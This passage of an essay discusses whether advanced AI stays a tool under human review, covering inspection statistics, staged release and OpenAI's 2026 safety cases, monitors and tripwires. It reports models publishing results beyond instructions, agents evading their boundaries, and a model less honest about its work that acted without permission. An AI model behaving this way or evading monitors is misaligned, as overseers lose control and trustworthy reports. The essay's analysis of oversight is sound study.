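If inspectors catch only a fraction d of dangerous plans, the bound after n approvals becomes 3/(nd). With d at one half, 1,000 approved plans leave a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent. If inspectors never notice a certain kind of danger, d is zero for that kind, and no number of approvals bounds its rate. This is a realistic worry, because people examining faulty models in experiments often missed faults that nobody had warned them about.

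Automation also changes how people use the program. While a person reviews every plan, users may ask mostly for things they can check, and the reviewer can question a strange request. Once the program acts without review, people may give it longer and less familiar tasks. Its earlier record would then not be representative of the tasks it now performs.

Understanding how a system works can let engineers apply its track record to cases that nobody has tried. An engineer who knows that a pump controller reads only the temperature, and switches the pump on above 80 degrees, can test it mostly around 80. Without that knowledge, the engineer has only the pump's past results to go on and has to keep recording how often it works.

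A proof can reduce the estimated risk further than inspection alone, as long as its assumptions hold. Suppose developers are 99.9 per cent sure of those assumptions, and that if they are false, a clean record over only 1,000 inspected plans leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance that the next plan will fail. The overall chance of failure is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But the 99.9 per cent is a judgement about the specification and the system's surroundings, where most failures of verified software have originated.

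### Why people leave the loop

Even if developers knew how much inspection was enough, they might not wait for it. Yudkowsky's examples of software that acts without human approval included memory allocation, stability control and high-frequency trading. Stability control has to brake a car that is starting to skid before the driver could read a request for approval.

Stability control fits Karnofsky's account better than it might seem, because the system has a narrow job and engineers can test it thoroughly before they trust it. Trading is more worrying. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen calls this unsurprising, since a high-frequency firm can't keep many people in its loops and stay profitable, and the few it keeps may not find the problem before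 the losses mount.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to make a plan and a person takes ten minutes to check it. If developers make the program ten times faster, the job drops from 20 minutes to 11, but it can never take less than ten while the person checks. Without the check, the faster program finishes in one minute. The owner therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the program improves.

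Reviewers may also stop improving on the program's suggestions. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, less expert players did well by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, many games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings. A person who rarely overrules the program also gets less practice at judging when to do so.

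Branwen adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a program that can act can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think. He offers a proof that an agent never performs worse than a tool, since it can match the tool by only reporting whenever acting wouldn't help. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof also covers only performance, so an owner who fears one catastrophic action might still prefer the tool. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift from tools to agents.

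Karnofsky, by contrast, thought that AGI would be a tool by default. He also wrote in 2012 that such a tool could help so much with the problem of safe AI that it would make earlier theoretical work on it moot.

### Agents in 2026

Karnofsky's prediction held up fairly well for several years. The chatbots of the early 2020s had broad abilities but mostly answered questions and left users to act. By 2026 companies were also letting models act for hours at a time, particularly on code. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated code reviews had overtaken human ones. AI now helps with safety research, as Karnofsky hoped, but Chen and colleagues' automated researchers were agents, since they ran their own experiments.

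These examples come from software and AI companies, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. They fit Branwen's prediction about where automation would move fastest, but they don't show that hospitals or power stations have automated as much.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the company learned by letting some employees use a model that could work on a problem on its own for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post results only on the office messaging service Slack, but the model also published them on a public code site because the benchmark's instructions included that step. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from this and other incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks.

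OpenAI also found that a sequence of actions could lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even when each action looked acceptable. Its new monitor therefore examines the whole sequence, and can pause the work and ask the user to review it. The finding is a problem for Karnofsky's idea of automating one reviewed step at a time. If a tool gets separate permissions to read files, run programs and send messages, nobody may have reviewed what it can do with all three.

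When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, that record alone supports about a 50% chance of several more weeks without serious evasion. The replays add some evidence, but there were too few to establish that a serious failure is very rare.

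### Proposals to keep AI as a tool

Developers may not stop at building tools, so some researchers have proposed ways to get the benefits of powerful AI without general-purpose agents. These proposals differ in what they require people to understand.

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. One service might design a protein, another predict its side effects and another look for flaws in the design, while people decided what to make. Services could also automate the development of new services, so he thought rapid progress didn't require a single agent with long-term goals.

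People could use such a system without looking inside each service, but they would need to know what each one is for and how it passes its results to others. That may be hard with thousands of services, for the reason Zittrain gave about systems that feed into one another. The boundaries also have to work, and OpenAI's agents got around theirs in July 2026.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. It would form theories that explain its data, estimate how likely each is, and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One use would be to check an agent's proposed action a by averaging over the theories T:

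P(harm | a, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(harm | T, a)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.001 chance that the action will cause harm, while a rival has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 0.2 chance. The overall chance of harm is 0.0009 + 0.02, or about 2.1 per cent. A guard that blocks anything above 1 per cent would stop the action, even though the risk under the more likely theory is only 0.1 per cent.

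This partly answers Tallinn's complaint that Karnofsky's prediction function hid every problem, because the system would have to state its theories and its uncertainty. But the guard works only if some theory on the list includes the harm and gets a realistic probability. People would also need a definition of harm and evidence that the probabilities are accurate, and for very rare disasters, that evidence has the same limits as any other testing.

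*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the view that it is something like a separate species. The paper offers this as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan treats inventing a method, building products with it and adopting those products as separate steps. He also says that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

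Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control is less strict than Karnofsky's. They see many options between a person approving every action and a machine acting alone, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They also expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to learn from failures. Under their approach, engineers must understand the system around the model well enough to contain its mistakes, but they don't have to explain its individual outputs.

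*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The essay also argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had largely the same argument about which class of past cases AI belongs to. Evidence about whether permissions and cut-offs keep working as models improve would help settle the dispute. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a warning, though the company noticed the failures and limited access in response.

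Two proposals in 2025 used the word "tool". The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, described a future in which people get most of the benefits of advanced AI from specialised systems they direct. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, argued that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He proposed limits on computing power and strict liability for harm to keep developers from building systems with all three, and wanted to encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of them.

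Regulators could apply such a rule without knowing what a model computes internally, but they would need good measurements of its autonomy and generality. Autonomy is difficult to regulate because programmers can easily add it. In Karnofsky's pseudocode, they would only have to change the last line. A limit on computing power is harder to evade this way because it applies regardless of that line, but computing power is a crude measure of danger, and the limit may also prevent useful tools.

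### Release in stages

AI companies have not adopted a general rule against agents. Most of their safety work concerns how far a model may go before the next check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies twelve companies with policies of this kind, the earliest from a pilot in September 2023, and describes evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review to pass from each stage to the next:

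1. In research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which isolate it from other systems, with no live internet access.
2. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and the company monitors every use that involves tools.
3. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access.

OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring early on, when it knows least about the model's behaviour, and more on the model's own alignment once the model has wider access. It uses several layers of protection in case one fails. As with Butler and Finelli's multiple software versions, the layers provide much less protection if the same weakness can defeat several of them.

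The stages have stopped at least one release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It would also proceed with tasks without asking the user's permission. Both faults matter especially for automation, because someone who no longer checks each action depends on the model to ask when it should and to report accurately afterwards.

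OpenAI has used the same gradual approach within training. In August it said it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, while it studied smaller runs. Studying smaller runs first is cheaper and safer than starting with the largest. But a larger run can produce abilities that the smaller ones didn't, so good behaviour by models from the smaller runs is only indirect evidence of how a model from the largest run will behave.

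### Arguing that a run is safe

Other industries with this problem use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an organised, evidence-based argument that a particular use of a system would be safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the claim to a particular context. A safety case for employees using a model in a sandbox would not cover selling it to the public.

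On 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to an earlier stage in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

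The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines cover only this type of training. Developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, track whether the model recognises tests, and attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for its written reasoning might learn to make that reasoning look acceptable.

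If the person on call doesn't respond to a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed a similar idea that Tallinn called "tripwires", which would shut down an AGI if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Tallinn wanted the AGI to be unaware of them.

Another team member must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should look for its cause by removing parts of the training or by sampling the model's behaviour again. Such an analysis would have been a valuable addition to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update.

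Outside assessors are to check some of these claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI made agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

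The claims depend on one another, which a list of test scores wouldn't show. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, an absence of known attempts is much weaker evidence, just as approvals mean little when inspectors miss a kind of danger. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so OpenAI can't assume that monitors would detect this reasoning.

Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but pointed out that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also thought that OpenAI's guidelines would not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, even if the company fully followed them. One of his worries was that they rely on a list of risks, which can omit the one that matters.

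OpenAI has since proposed that every company show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. The company wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

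This is closer to Karnofsky's loop than to Yudkowsky's plans. Developers run a model, study what it does, change it and widen its access as their confidence grows. But Karnofsky wanted people to inspect a plan before anything acted on it, whereas OpenAI's models act during training, inside a sandbox, and other models do much of the monitoring. Like the proof-first approach, the safety case requires an argument before the run goes ahead. Most of the evidence in that argument still comes from tests and earlier, smaller runs, so it can't show that the chance of disaster is as low as one in a million.
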